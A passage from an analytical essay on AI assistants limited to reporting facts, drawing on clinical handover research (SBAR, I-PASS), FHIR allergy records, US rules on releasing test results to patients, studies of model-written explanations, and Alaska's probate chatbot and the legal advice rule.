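The parts that require a judgement seem among the hardest to get people to say. Staff at OSF Healthcare, an American hospital group, took to SBAR quickly but hesitated to give doctors a recommendation, according to Relias Media's *SBAR checklist can cut risk at patient handoff*, so OSF encouraged doctors to ask for one. Doctors can also leave out judgements. *Evaluation of a Novel Handoff Communication Strategy* compared 110 recorded handovers from emergency doctors before an SBAR variant was introduced with 110 afterwards. The doctors gave a working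 diagnosis about 95% of the time in both periods, but stated the severity of the illness in only 7.3% of handovers before and 14.5% after. A study can reveal little about the benefit of stating severity if most speakers leave it out.

### I-PASS in nine hospitals

The evidence for I-PASS is stronger. Doctors use it to hand over patients at the end of a shift. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. The speaker therefore begins by judging how ill the patient is. Only the patient summary is mainly a report. The action list consists of directives, and a contingency plan is usually a conditional directive, such as "If her blood pressure drops below 90, call the surgeon." At the end, the incoming doctor repeats the main points.

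In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) studied 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, before and after trainee paediatricians learned I-PASS. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable adverse events, which are injuries caused by such errors, fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable injuries hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8), which makes it less likely that the improvement came from having healthier patients in the second period. Handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods.

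Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, but McCarthy and colleagues note that they rose at one. Medication errors did not decrease.

Along with the headings, the hospitals also introduced a two-hour workshop for doctors, an hour of role play, a computer module, posters and a logo. Senior staff watched doctors' handovers and gave them feedback. Any of these could have reduced errors, so the study can't isolate the effect of saying how ill a patient is.

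Later studies have mostly confirmed that I-PASS improves handovers, but they give much less support for the fall in harm. *Handoff improvement and adverse event reduction programme implementation in paediatric intensive care units in Argentina*, a 2021 trial, introduced I-PASS in six units at staggered, randomly assigned times. Doctors included significantly more of the required items, but the rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 patient days both with and without I-PASS. The ratio of the two rates had a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 1.34, which just excludes a reduction as large as the 30% in the North American study. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that handovers were still better after 18 months, again without a significant change in patients' outcomes.

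McCarthy and colleagues rate the evidence for I-PASS as moderate, although nearly all of the favourable results come from its developers and neither of the two randomised trials found a significant benefit for patients. They point out that outcomes such as deaths and length of stay are too crude to detect most handover errors. This is a reasonable explanation for some of the negative results, but a less convincing one for the Argentine study, which counted preventable adverse events.

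To isolate the effect of requiring a judgement, a trial would give two groups of doctors the same training and forms that differed only in whether they asked for an assessment. The closest study in the review by McCarthy and colleagues is a German trial with 1,038 admissions to intensive care. Doctors used a tablet with either an extended SBAR checklist or a checklist of mostly administrative facts, such as vaccination and insurance status. Deaths, length of stay and readmissions did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial did not isolate the effect of the assessment, because the SBAR checklist also added a read-back and a section on risks.

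The case for stating a judgement therefore rests more on what goes wrong without one than on proof that it saves patients.

### Repeating the message

In closed-loop communication, one person gives a message, the other repeats it, and the first confirms or corrects it. If a doctor orders 50 mg and the nurse reads back "fifteen", the doctor can catch the mistake. *Reducing patient harm through in situ simulation* describes emergency drills in which maternity staff practised this along with SBAR. The last step of I-PASS works similarly, and Fierce Healthcare describes doctors in the nine-hospital study writing down instructions and reading them back.

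In teach-back, the receiver explains the message in their own words. Clinicians mostly use it with patients, for example by asking someone with a new inhaler to explain when they will use it. Reading a message back shows that the receiver heard it, and teach-back also shows how they understood it.

A report-only assistant could use both methods, since it is allowed to ask questions. After reading out the café's record, it could ask the parent, "What have you understood about peanuts in the pesto?" If the parent replies that there are none, the assistant can repeat that nobody has filled in the peanut box. This would catch some false implicatures that the formal definition of a permitted output misses.

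If the parent says "So it's fine for him" at the confirming step and the assistant answers "That's right", the assistant has called the pesto safe. It should only restate the record, even when the parent has understood it.

The assistant can also read back what the user has said, as in "You've told me that your son is allergic to peanuts. Is that right?" This question relies on the parent's message rather than the kitchen's record, so the developer would have to add the user's messages to R, the stock of entries. The assistant could then catch a mistyped allergen before looking up the wrong field.

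People don't always ask questions unprompted. *Handover patterns* reports that doctors taking over patients in intensive care asked roughly four questions per handover, and asked none in only two of 40 handovers. But the doctors in Houston seldom asked about the finding they were missing. An assistant that always asks would not depend on the user's habits, but a parent who has to explain every answer back may soon stop using it.

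### Why an allergy list is empty

Handovers often include allergies, and "no allergies listed" can mean several things. FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, provides ways to distinguish these meanings. According to SMART Health IT's *How does FHIR express uncertainty and negation?*, software can attach a code to an empty allergy list to explain why it is empty. *List Empty Reasons*, published by HL7, the organisation behind FHIR, includes the code "nil known".

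Another code, "not asked", means that nobody has tried to find out whether the list should contain anything. In *Empty List Reason*, a post on a forum for FHIR developers, Salisbury (2018) takes "not asked" to mean that the clinician hasn't asked about allergies, whereas "no known allergies" implies that the clinician has.

FHIR also allows "no known allergy" as its own entry, as in HL7's sample *Allergyintolerance-nka.json*, dated 6 August 2015. The table gives wording that an assistant could use for different records.

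| What the record contains | What the assistant could report |
|---|---|
| An entry for "no known allergy" | "An entry dated 6 August 2015 gives no known allergy." |
| An entry for "no known medication allergy" | "The record gives no known allergy to medicines. That entry doesn't cover food." |
| An empty list with the reason "not asked" | "The record shows that nobody has asked this patient about allergies." |
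| An empty list with no reason | "The allergy list is empty, and nobody has recorded why." |

A doctor about to prescribe penicillin could reasonably rely on the first entry after checking its date. For the last two, the doctor would need to ask the patient or a relative. If the assistant said "No allergies are listed" each time, the statement would be accurate but would hide this difference.

Not all hospital software stores the distinction between "no known allergies" and "not asked" in the same way. Oracle's *Allergy Intolerance* describes a system that has codes for "no known allergies" and "no known medication allergies" but returns an empty response for "not asked". An assistant connected to that system would have to turn the empty response into a gap report. A search with too narrow a filter could also return nothing, so the developer would need to check that the query covers every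 kind of allergy.

HL7 at one stage advised against using empty lists for "no known allergies", so that software could find all allergy information in one place. The information may be recorded as an individual entry or as a "nil known" code on a list, so an assistant that checks only one of these could miss it and wrongly tell a doctor that nobody had asked about allergies.

### Who should supply the judgement

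SBAR requires a judgement from trained people who can see the patient and are accountable for what they say, so it doesn't follow that assistants should give assessments and recommendations too. Priya may have noticed that Mrs Hale is grey and no longer making sense hours before anyone enters that in the record. Two patients with the same numbers may need different treatment, so a model that has only the record is in the same position as the models that had to approve factory commands without sensor readings.

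The doctor can also ask Priya for her reasons and may know from experience how often she is right. Kaiser Permanente's rule that a doctor always comes when called depends on nurses calling because they are worried. A program that called a doctor for every abnormal reading would soon make the rule unworkable.

A model's assessment would not necessarily be worse than a nurse's. Models don't get tired, and they can read a long record faster than a person can. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, a blinded comparison from July 2026, found that model-written one-line summaries of patients scored higher than doctors' own for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The comparison used past cases, so it could not show how patients would be affected if doctors relied on the summaries.

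Other recent results are less favourable. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a 2026 study from a Dutch hospital, compared 292 pairs of summaries. Clinicians rated the model's summaries as similarly correct to the doctors' but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the model's.

A model that is supposed to report can also draw conclusions. In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, a model rewrote 60 heart-scan reports for patients. In one, it wrongly inferred from a single abnormality in the heart's electrical conduction that the patient needed a pacemaker. One error in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, and this error could badly frighten someone.

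Models have also begun to draft handovers. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, a March 2026 study from several hospitals in Taiwan, describes a system that produces drafts quickly, though nurses still have to review and revise them. Its developers have not yet compared the drafts with the nurses' final versions, which would show what kinds of mistakes the model makes. It would be especially useful to know how often nurses rewrite the assessment, since a tired nurse might approve one she would not have made herself.

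A more cautious design would have the model organise what the nurse says. Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, compared language models on this kind of task, using artificial handovers. Before Priya's call, a report-only assistant could ask her, "What do you think is wrong?" and "What do you want the doctor to do?" It could then send the doctor the latest readings and "Priya thinks Mrs Hale has sepsis and wants you to come now." The assistant would be reporting Priya's own inference and directive. If she left the assessment blank, it could tell the doctor, who would then know to ask her.

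## Test results: facts released to patients before anyone explains them

Since April 2021, federal rules under the 21st Century Cures Act have often let patients in the United States open a blood count or biopsy report on their phones before any doctor has looked at it. These patients are in much the same position as a doctor who hears Mrs Hale's readings without Priya's assessment, except that most have no medical training. The rules have created a very large, uncontrolled test of reporting without interpretation. The portals that deliver the results are ordinary software, and language models are involved only when patients try to find out what the results mean.

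Released test results only partly show what happens when patients get facts without interpretation. A blood result is usually a number next to a reference range, but a radiology or pathology report already contains a specialist's conclusions written for another doctor, which the patient may not understand.

### What the rule forbids

The Act prohibits "information blocking", which means interfering with access to electronic health information. Before the rule, many hospitals delayed or withheld results that patients might misread or find distressing, such as those from HIV tests, genetic tests for Huntington's disease and biopsies that might show cancer.

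The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the US health department office responsible for the rule, interprets the rule strictly. The trade publication HealthLeaders quotes ONC guidance that delaying lab results "for any period of time" so that a clinician can review them would probably count as interference. ONC's *FAQ Topics* (2021) adds that a blanket delay of several days does not qualify for the exception for preventing harm.

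That exception is narrow. Under the federal regulations in force in August 2026, as published on eCFR, whoever withholds a result must reasonably believe that doing so will substantially reduce a risk of harm, and must withhold no more than necessary. A clinician who has treated the patient must normally judge the risk for that individual, unless the data itself seems wrong. According to ONC's *FAQ Topics*, when a hospital withholds results from the patient, the risk must be of physical harm. A doctor could therefore withhold a result that might drive a particular patient to suicide, but not one that the patient would simply learn about alone on a Friday night, even if it showed a tumour.

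Patients can also ask for a delay, as long as nobody pressures them into it. For example, ONC says they might agree to wait three days or until the clinician has reviewed the result.

AMGA, an association of medical groups, wants mental and emotional harm to count and clinicians to be allowed to hold sensitive results for up to 72 hours. It renewed its objections after ONC signalled stricter enforcement in September 2025, according to TechTarget.

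### What patients think of it

Most patients who answer surveys like the rule. *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 8,139 patients and carers who had used the portals of four American academic medical centres. Of those who answered the question, 95.7% wanted to keep receiving results immediately, even if their clinician had not yet reviewed them, as did 95.3% of those with abnormal results.

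Of the people whose results were not normal, 16.5% felt more worried after reading them, compared with 5.0% of those with normal results. The "not normal" group included people who didn't know whether their results were normal. The difference can't be attributed to the portal, since an abnormal result would also worry people who heard it from a doctor, and the survey had no comparison group who heard from a doctor first.

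Only 18.8% of the people who received the survey responded, and everyone eligible had already chosen to open results online. Respondents had a median age of 64 and were mostly white and highly educated. Someone who found a cancer diagnosis on the portal and never logged in again would be unlikely to appear in the data.

The survey also asked about preference and worry, but neither measures understanding. Almost half of those who read a result before hearing from a clinician felt less worried afterwards. Many no doubt had good reason to, but a patient who misreads a serious result as harmless also feels less worried. Later papers sometimes overstate the preference finding. *Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release*, for example, describes it as a preference for the portal over hearing from a clinician, but respondents did not have to choose between the two.

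*Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026) gives a better idea of how many patients understand what they read. It uses 2024 national survey data on 6,045 adults with recent tests, including people who didn't use a portal. About 58% had seen results before hearing from their clinician, and 66% of these thought they had understood the results and what they meant for their care "well" or "very well". So roughly one in five of the patients surveyed had read a result early and, by their own account, not understood it well. The true share could be higher, because people who misunderstand a result often don't know it.

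Among patients most comfortable with digital tools, 77% understood their early results, compared with 53% of those least comfortable. Only 28% of all patients recalled being offered a choice about seeing results before a clinician could discuss them.

Not all patients choose to see their results immediately when given the option. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a 2026 review, describes a Dutch portal where most users chose a one-day delay, though some later shortened it. Parents of children with cancer preferred to hear abnormal results from the child's doctor.

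### More messages, but not more complaints

Vanderbilt University Medical Center, in Tennessee, used to delay many kinds of test results by one to 14 days. Patients saw 10.4% of these results before their clinicians did. After the hospital ended the delays in January 2021, the share rose to 40.3%, as Steitz, Sulieman and colleagues (2021) found in *Association of Immediate Release of Test Results to Patients*. The median number of messages patients sent within six hours of opening such a result rose from 77.5 to 146 a day. The daily numbers varied widely, and the researchers did not analyse the messages' content, but the near doubling suggests that many patients wanted someone to explain what they had just read.

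*Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act* cites a similar finding from another study, in which 83.8% of 249 practitioners reported more calls from patients once the delays ended. Formal complaints did not increase at the one institution studied in *Unsolicited Patient Complaints Following the 21st Century Cures Act Information-Blocking Rule*, although some complaints concerned the policy. This fits the surveys, since patients can be glad to have a result and still need help with it.

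*Don't Worry, We'll Call You*, a November 2026 article about cancer tests, recommends that clinicians prepare patients with a short conversation when ordering the test, partly because patients often don't know when anyone will contact them. Steitz and colleagues found no significant link between getting an explanation before the test and worrying less. But they asked whether someone had explained the reason for the test, which is different from explaining what will appear on the portal and when the doctor will call.

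### Sonographers who tell parents what they see

British pregnancy scans show another way to give people results immediately. The sonographer sees the findings while performing the scan and tells the parents in the same room. In some other countries, including the US and Australia, whether the person scanning may do this depends on their profession and what they have found.

UK sonographers were speaking directly to parents before 2020, but they had no agreed wording until that year. *Communication coaching for sonographers (CCS)* puts the practice at about 20 years old. Johnson, Arezina and colleagues (2020) brought together sonographers, midwives, charities and others to write the wording, in *UK consensus guidelines for the delivery of unexpected news in obstetric ultrasound*. The guidelines are known as ASCKS, after their headings: avoid assumptions, set up the scan, clear and honest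 information, kindness, and self-care.

One reason for sonographers to speak at once is that parents also draw conclusions from silence. Anxious parents watch the sonographer's face for clues, so a sonographer who had to leave all news to a doctor could still alarm them without speaking. A mother quoted in *The effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on UK parent experiences* described a mostly silent scan that ended with her not "even being sure everything was okay". Many parents who felt uninformed searched for answers later, often without finding reassurance. Parents in *Parents’ Experiences With Ultrasound During Pregnancy With a Lethal Fetal Diagnosis* wanted to know as much as possible at every scan.

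Under the guidelines, a sonographer may do more than a report-only assistant but less than a doctor. If the baby has died, the sonographer asserts this plainly. For a possible health condition, the sonographer describes the finding, says it is unexpected, and explains the need for a referral. Sonographers may not give guesses, percentages or diagnoses that go beyond the available information, and they should not ask parents to make decisions during the scan. If a finding is uncertain, they should say so and not give only the best or worst case.

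The sonographer also gives the technical term with a plain translation, and writes the term down. Johnson and colleagues recommend this in the guidelines because most parents will search the internet, and are more likely to find misleading information without the right term. Johnson and colleagues thus assume that parents will keep making inferences at home, and try to give them a better starting point.

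Evidence that parents want immediate news is reasonably consistent, but it comes largely from interviews and other accounts of their experiences. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet tested whether their wording improves care. The wording also relies partly on the sonographer being there to answer the next question, whereas a patient reading results on a portal at midnight usually has no one to ask.

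### Where the unexplained result goes next

Patients who can't interpret a result often look it up. In a study by Steitz and colleagues, about 70% of the patients who sought more information searched the internet. The paper reports this share as 39.9% of 5,318 patients, but its table shows that 2,303 of them sought no more information. Only 14% of the 5,318 asked another health professional.

The survey took place in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and patients can now paste the whole report into a chatbot. It is hard to say how many do. Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues (2026) say in *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* that patients have begun to ask general chatbots about results, but they cite a podcast interview with OpenAI's chief executive. Better evidence comes from a survey published in 2024, which found that one in six American adults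 consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. That figure covers all health questions, not just test results, and is probably higher by now. A general chatbot usually lacks the patient's medical history, and the patient has to give it private information.

Tai-Seale and colleagues tested an assistant inside the portal. It ran on GPT-4.1 with instructions to provide information "based solely on the test results provided" and never to invent results. These instructions limit the assistant's source but not its speech acts. One patient, whose pathology report listed several polyps in the colon, asked, "How much should I be worried about these polyps?" No pathology report contains the answer, so any direct reply would be an inference.

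The 131 volunteers rated the assistant as easy to use, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. Nobody systematically checked its answers for errors, so these ratings are little evidence of its safety. The researchers thought the patient with polyps should have known to ask a more specific question, because one polyp was benign but large enough to need follow-up. However, frightened patients are likely to ask more generally how worried they should be.

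### Explanations written by models

Models can make reports much easier to read. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports. Patients and other lay readers rated their understanding at 4.04 out of 5 for the simplified versions and 2.16 for the originals. About 7.2% of the simplified reports contained an error, and 0.9% contained a clinically significant one, though the second figure comes from only two studies. Nearly all the studies used OpenAI's GPT models, many of them several generations old, so current models may well make fewer errors.

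The ratings measure how well people felt they understood, which can differ from how well they actually understood. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, a 2025 study, 26% of patients were confident they understood the original reports, and 98% were confident they understood the summaries. Radiologists judged that 83% of the summaries represented the findings very or extremely well. Patients must therefore have felt confident about most of the weaker summaries too. A reader who struggles with the original has no way to notice what the summary left out or made sound more certain.

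Hospitals can have a clinician check each explanation before the patient sees it. At Stanford, a tool running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted comments on results for clinicians to edit and send. Shah, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, surveyed the 244 clinicians who had tried it, and 93 replied. Of these, 72% found it useful for lab results, and the median estimate of time saved was 1.1 minutes per result. But 13 of their 16 written remarks about accuracy were negative. Some complained that the drafts skipped abnormal lab values or explained them incorrectly. One objected to the phrase "this is common for your age", a kind of reassurance that a report-only assistant is not allowed to give.

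The study did not measure how much clinicians changed the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers a related use, models drafting replies to patients' messages. In real hospitals, few clinicians used these drafts, and those who did almost always had to edit them. Having clinicians check drafts also brings back the delay the rule was meant to remove, unless the hospital releases the result immediately and sends the explanation later.

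### What people did with a model's advice

Even a correct explanation helps only if the patient acts on it sensibly. The best evidence on this is a trial that PRISMA's builders cite as a warning. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios about symptoms, such as a student's sudden, severe headache. Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some could consult one of three language models. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

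The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how each model did alone and how often it named a relevant condition while talking to a participant.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one in conversation | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

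Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better, naming one in somewhat under half of cases. In both groups, only about 43% of responses gave the right course of action.

The models lost much of their advantage partly because participants often left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, participants began by giving only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those they never gave the rest. The models also misread some messages, and small differences in wording could change their answers greatly. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The models told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

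Participants then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

The participants were not ill, and real fear might make people either more careful or less. The trial ran from August to October 2024 and used models from that year. There seems to be no published repeat with members of the public using newer models. Tests without human users have had mixed results. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, in which the service advised care within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. *Evaluation format, not only model capability,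 shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated that evaluation with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its results suggest that the test's format, such as making the model choose from four lettered answers, affects how often models appear to fail.

Better models would not necessarily close the gap. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A company that tested its assistant only on simulated patients could easily miss the problem.

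### Who ends up drawing the conclusion

When a hospital forbids its assistant to interpret test results, patients do it themselves or take the report to a search engine or a chatbot without that limit. The hospital can truthfully say that its assistant never reassured anyone, but its patients get their reassurance from a tool it can't check. Doctors who read lines copied from guidelines also have to draw their own conclusions, but they are trained to do so.

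The trial by Bean and colleagues supports only part of this argument. People without a model often chose the wrong action, so leaving the inference to them is risky. But people whose model was free to draw conclusions did no better, so lifting the restriction would not have helped. Unlike the models in the trial, an assistant inside a portal can read the result directly instead of relying on the patient to describe it. It would still need to know about symptoms, and the patient would still have to decide what to do with its answer.

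Supporters of immediate release can reply that patients want to read their results early and draw their own conclusions. Steitz and colleagues suggest that patients may value choosing where and with whom they read bad news, and having time to prepare questions. This is a strong argument against withholding results, but not against explaining them.

The harder objection is that a wrong explanation can be worse than none. Suppose 1,000 patients open an unexplained result and 340 don't understand it well, as in the national survey. Suppose a model's explanations would help half of those 340 understand, and that nine explanations would contain a clinically significant error, as in the review by Alabed and colleagues. The explanations would then help 170 patients and endanger nine. They would do more good than harm unless the average error was more than about 19 times as bad as the average misunderstanding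 they cleared up.

These figures come from different patients and kinds of tests, so 19 is only a rough guide, but it suggests treating different kinds of results differently. Someone who misunderstands a cholesterol reading may lose a night's sleep, and a wrong explanation would seldom be 19 times worse. A wrong explanation of a biopsy that made a cancer sound harmless could be far more than 19 times worse, especially if nobody followed up. In the survey by Steitz and colleagues, 12.6% of patients said no one had ever contacted them about their result.

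For results like the biopsy, a hospital could keep the assistant from drawing conclusions and still give patients more than the bare report. As with guideline lines, the assistant could show plain-language versions that clinicians wrote in advance, and it could suggest questions for the appointment. *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data*, a July 2026 study, used models to write such questions from patients' records and notes that question prompt lists consistently improve recall and communication. The patient with polyps might get "How large was the biggest one, and when do I need another colonoscopy?"

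The assistant can also ask about symptoms such as bleeding or weight loss and pass the answers to the clinician. Doctors rely heavily on such questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an older study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough for the correct diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. Finally, the assistant should say who will explain the result and when. A patient who is told "Dr Osei will phone you tomorrow morning" may be willing to wait. If the next appointment is in three weeks, the patient will probably enter the report into a general chatbot by the evening.

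## Court procedure: Alaska's probate assistant and the ban on legal advice

In most of the United States, court staff may give people without a lawyer facts about the law and the legal process (legal information), but may not tell a particular person what to do (legal advice). Most experience with this rule comes from human clerks and self-help staff, but in January 2026 Alaska's courts released a language-model assistant that works under the same rule. The British government runs a similar assistant for official guidance.

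### Two reasons for the ban

Washington Courts' *What kind of legal help may court staff provide to the public?* says the limit exists because staff must remain neutral and must not practise law without authorisation. State laws reserve legal practice for licensed lawyers, mainly to protect the public from wrong information.

John Greacen, a former clerk of a federal appeals court, thought the licensing laws were a poor guide for court staff. Appeal judges had declined to define the practice of law and decided each case separately, so clerks could not apply the concept, and many withheld help to be safe. Greacen also thought clerks were unlikely to misinform anyone about procedure, since lawyers routinely ask them about it. He preferred a rule based on neutrality, and wrote in *No Legal Advice from Court Personnel* (Greacen, 1995) that staff must never tell one party anything they would not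 tell an opponent.

His distinction spread as more people came to court without lawyers. In the mid-1970s, only 2.5% of people filing uncontested divorces in New Haven had no lawyer. According to Greacen (2022), in *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice*, at least one side now lacks a lawyer in 72% of family cases and 76% of other civil cases in state courts. He counts 38 states and the District of Columbia with policies or training that use the distinction.

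The two reasons for the ban lead to different limits. Working out a filing deadline, for example, is an inference, and someone could lose their case if it is wrong. Many courts still let staff do it because they would do the same for either side. Staff also explain court orders and check forms for completeness. A clerk may therefore do much more than a report-only assistant.

But Greacen's argument relies on staff who know the procedures. The danger of misinformation, which he reasonably set aside for clerks, returns with a language model that makes things up.

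### Where court guides draw the line

Court guides often pair what staff can do with what they cannot. These sample questions follow the pairs in Greacen's 2022 article.

| Staff may answer | Staff may not answer |
|---|---|
| "What are my options?" | "Which option should I choose?" |
| "How do I raise this with the judge?" | "Is it wise to raise it?" |
| "How has the judge ruled in this case so far?" | "Will I win?" |
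| "Have I filled in every part of this form?" | "What should I write in this box?" |
| "Where can I find legal aid?" | "Who is a good lawyer?" |

Greacen also offers a quick test, under which staff can answer questions that begin with words such as "what", "when" or "how", but not those that contain "should" or "whether". This may help a clerk, but it would make a poor filter for software. Court Leader's Advantage's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) lists 89 of the questions that Alaska's developers wrote to test their assistant, and only one, "Should I get a lawyer?", contains either word. "What kind of probate case do I need to open?" would pass Greacen's test, although it calls for a conclusion about the user's own situation.

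The guides also disagree. *Giving Legal Advice Versus Providing Legal Information* (Mann and Calhoun, 2025), a training session for Arkansas court staff, classes interpreting a court procedure as advice, whereas Greacen lets staff explain procedures. In Australia, the Magistrates Court of Tasmania's *How court staff can help you* bars staff from telling people whether they "can" bring a case. A developer who only instructs a model to give information and not advice therefore leaves most of the rule undefined.

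Greacen's "website rule" treats anything on a court's website as legal information, which seems easier to program, but court websites also contain directives. For example, Alaska's court system recommends on its website that bereaved families get five to ten extra certified copies of the death certificate. A clerk can repeat that advice because it favors nobody. Courts therefore distinguish general statements from personal ones, unlike a report-only rule, which separates reports from conclusions and directives.

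When someone asks for advice, Greacen tells staff to answer a related question that they are allowed to answer. They should not reply that they can't give advice, because this starts an argument about what counts as advice. An assistant could easily follow the same approach. For example, if a woman asks whether to accept a settlement or go to trial, staff can offer her a handout on preparing for a trial and explain that the choice is hers.

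### How Alaska built its assistant

The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) answers questions about probate, the court process for transferring a dead person's property. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, wanted AVA to do much of what staff do on the court's family law helpline, where callers can explain their situation to a person. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026), the National Center for State Courts provided a grant and advice, and the lawyer Tom Martin built AVA through his company, LawDroid.

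The partners planned to finish AVA in three months. Runyon (2025) wrote in *Chatbots for justice* that it was in final testing in February 2025. The court did not release it until January 2026, according to the court managers' podcast Court Leader's Advantage (2026). Runyon mentions inaccurate inferences and inconsistent responses among the problems.

The developers intended AVA to use only the court's own probate pages. But when testers asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, although the state has no law school.

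This referral sent people to a place that doesn't exist, though referrals are normally among the safer speech acts. A program that printed referrals from a stored list could not have made that mistake. The Alaska Court System already had such a list in its *Finding a Lawyer and Other Resources*. It includes a referral service that gives callers the names of three lawyers, who charge no more than $125 for the first half-hour.

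The team tested AVA with 91 questions and had people review every answer. This took too long, so they cut the list to 16, or 15 according to Court Leader's Advantage. They kept some questions that AVA had got wrong, some complicated ones and some basic ones. If the 16 were a random sample of users' questions, a perfect score would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 17%, compared with about 3% for 91 questions. The short list is probably harder than a random sample, which makes a perfect score more reassuring, but it can cover only a small part of probate law.

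Someone also has to repeat the tests whenever the underlying model changes. With one setup, 20 queries cost about 11 cents, so the main expense is likely to be the reviewers' time.

Marz told NBC News that AVA needed to be 100% accurate because people could be harmed if they acted on a wrong or incomplete answer. She has since given up on matching the human helpline, at least until models improve.

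The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, a page of frequently asked questions, lists what AVA can and cannot do. AVA can explain types of probate, wills and the duties of a personal representative (the person who handles the estate), and identify forms a user may need. It cannot give legal advice, tell people what to do in their case, predict the outcome, represent them or file anything. It also cannot look over a completed form, although a clerk may. Each answer links to the court pages it is based on, and the court asks users to check them. The court keeps transcripts and may let outside organisations audit them.

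The Alaska Court System still offered AVA on its self-help website in May 2026. It is unclear whether the service is running now, and there seems to be no published accuracy figure.

### Taking out the condolences

Early versions of AVA offered condolences, which are expressives in Searle's scheme. The team removed them simply because users disliked them. Aubrie Souza, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, told NBC News that people in user tests were tired of hearing that everyone was sorry for their loss.

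Users want legal advice, which the ban prevents the assistant from giving. Removing condolences made the answers shorter and did little harm to users, who don't need condolences to find the right form.

Banning every expressive would need more care. The long test list also includes the message "My husband hits me." A reply that showed no concern could seem callous, and the user needs a referral to emergency help even though AVA covers only probate. Testing with ordinary probate questions would be unlikely to reveal either problem.

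### One question about a house

Suppose a woman asks AVA, "Do I have to open probate for my mother's house?" The Alaska Court System's *Getting Started* describes three ways to deal with property that does not pass to someone automatically. Two of them, informal and formal probate, require a court case. The third is an affidavit, a sworn statement that lets someone collect personal property without a case.

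The affidavit is available only if at least 30 days have passed since the death and nobody has opened a probate case. After subtracting debts, the dead person's vehicles must be worth no more than $100,000 and their other personal property no more than $50,000. The person must also have owned no real property (land and buildings), unless it passed to someone automatically. A house passes automatically if the owner recorded a Transfer on Death Deed naming who will inherit it.

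AVA could reply in several ways.

| Reply | Speech act | Within the court's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| "According to the court's page, a house with a recorded Transfer on Death Deed usually passes without probate." | Report | Yes |
| "Did your mother record a deed like that, and did anyone own the house with her?" | Question | Yes |
| "If someone owned a house alone and recorded no such deed, the affidavit isn't available, and the other two options require a court case." | Inference from general rules | Probably |
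| "Your mother owned the house alone and recorded no deed, so you have to open probate." | Inference about this user | No |
| "Open an informal case this month." | Directive | No |

The general inference combines several of the court's rules, so a report-only assistant could state it only if someone at the court had approved the sentence in advance. A clerk could probably state it, since it applies to everyone. The inference about this user adds only two facts, both of which she supplied. Most people could draw the second inference from the first on their own, and an assistant that refuses to draw it for them can seem pedantic.

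But the step can go wrong if the daughter is mistaken about who owned the house. If her parents held it as tenants by the entirety, a form of joint ownership for married couples, and her father is still alive, it passed to him automatically. The step can also go wrong if the "house" is a manufactured home on a rented plot. The court counts such a home as a vehicle if it is not permanently attached to the land, and the affidavit might then be enough. The daughter has no reason to mention these details, so a confident "yes" could lead her to start a court case she doesn't need.

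AVA could ask her about these details, but the court tells users not to give it "any personal, private, or financial information". A user who followed that instruction strictly could not state the amount of money, the type of property or who is claiming it, though the answer depends on all three, according to the court's own page. The court's examples of what to leave out are names, addresses, bank details and Social Security numbers, so the court could tell users that they may mention the type of ownership and a rough value.

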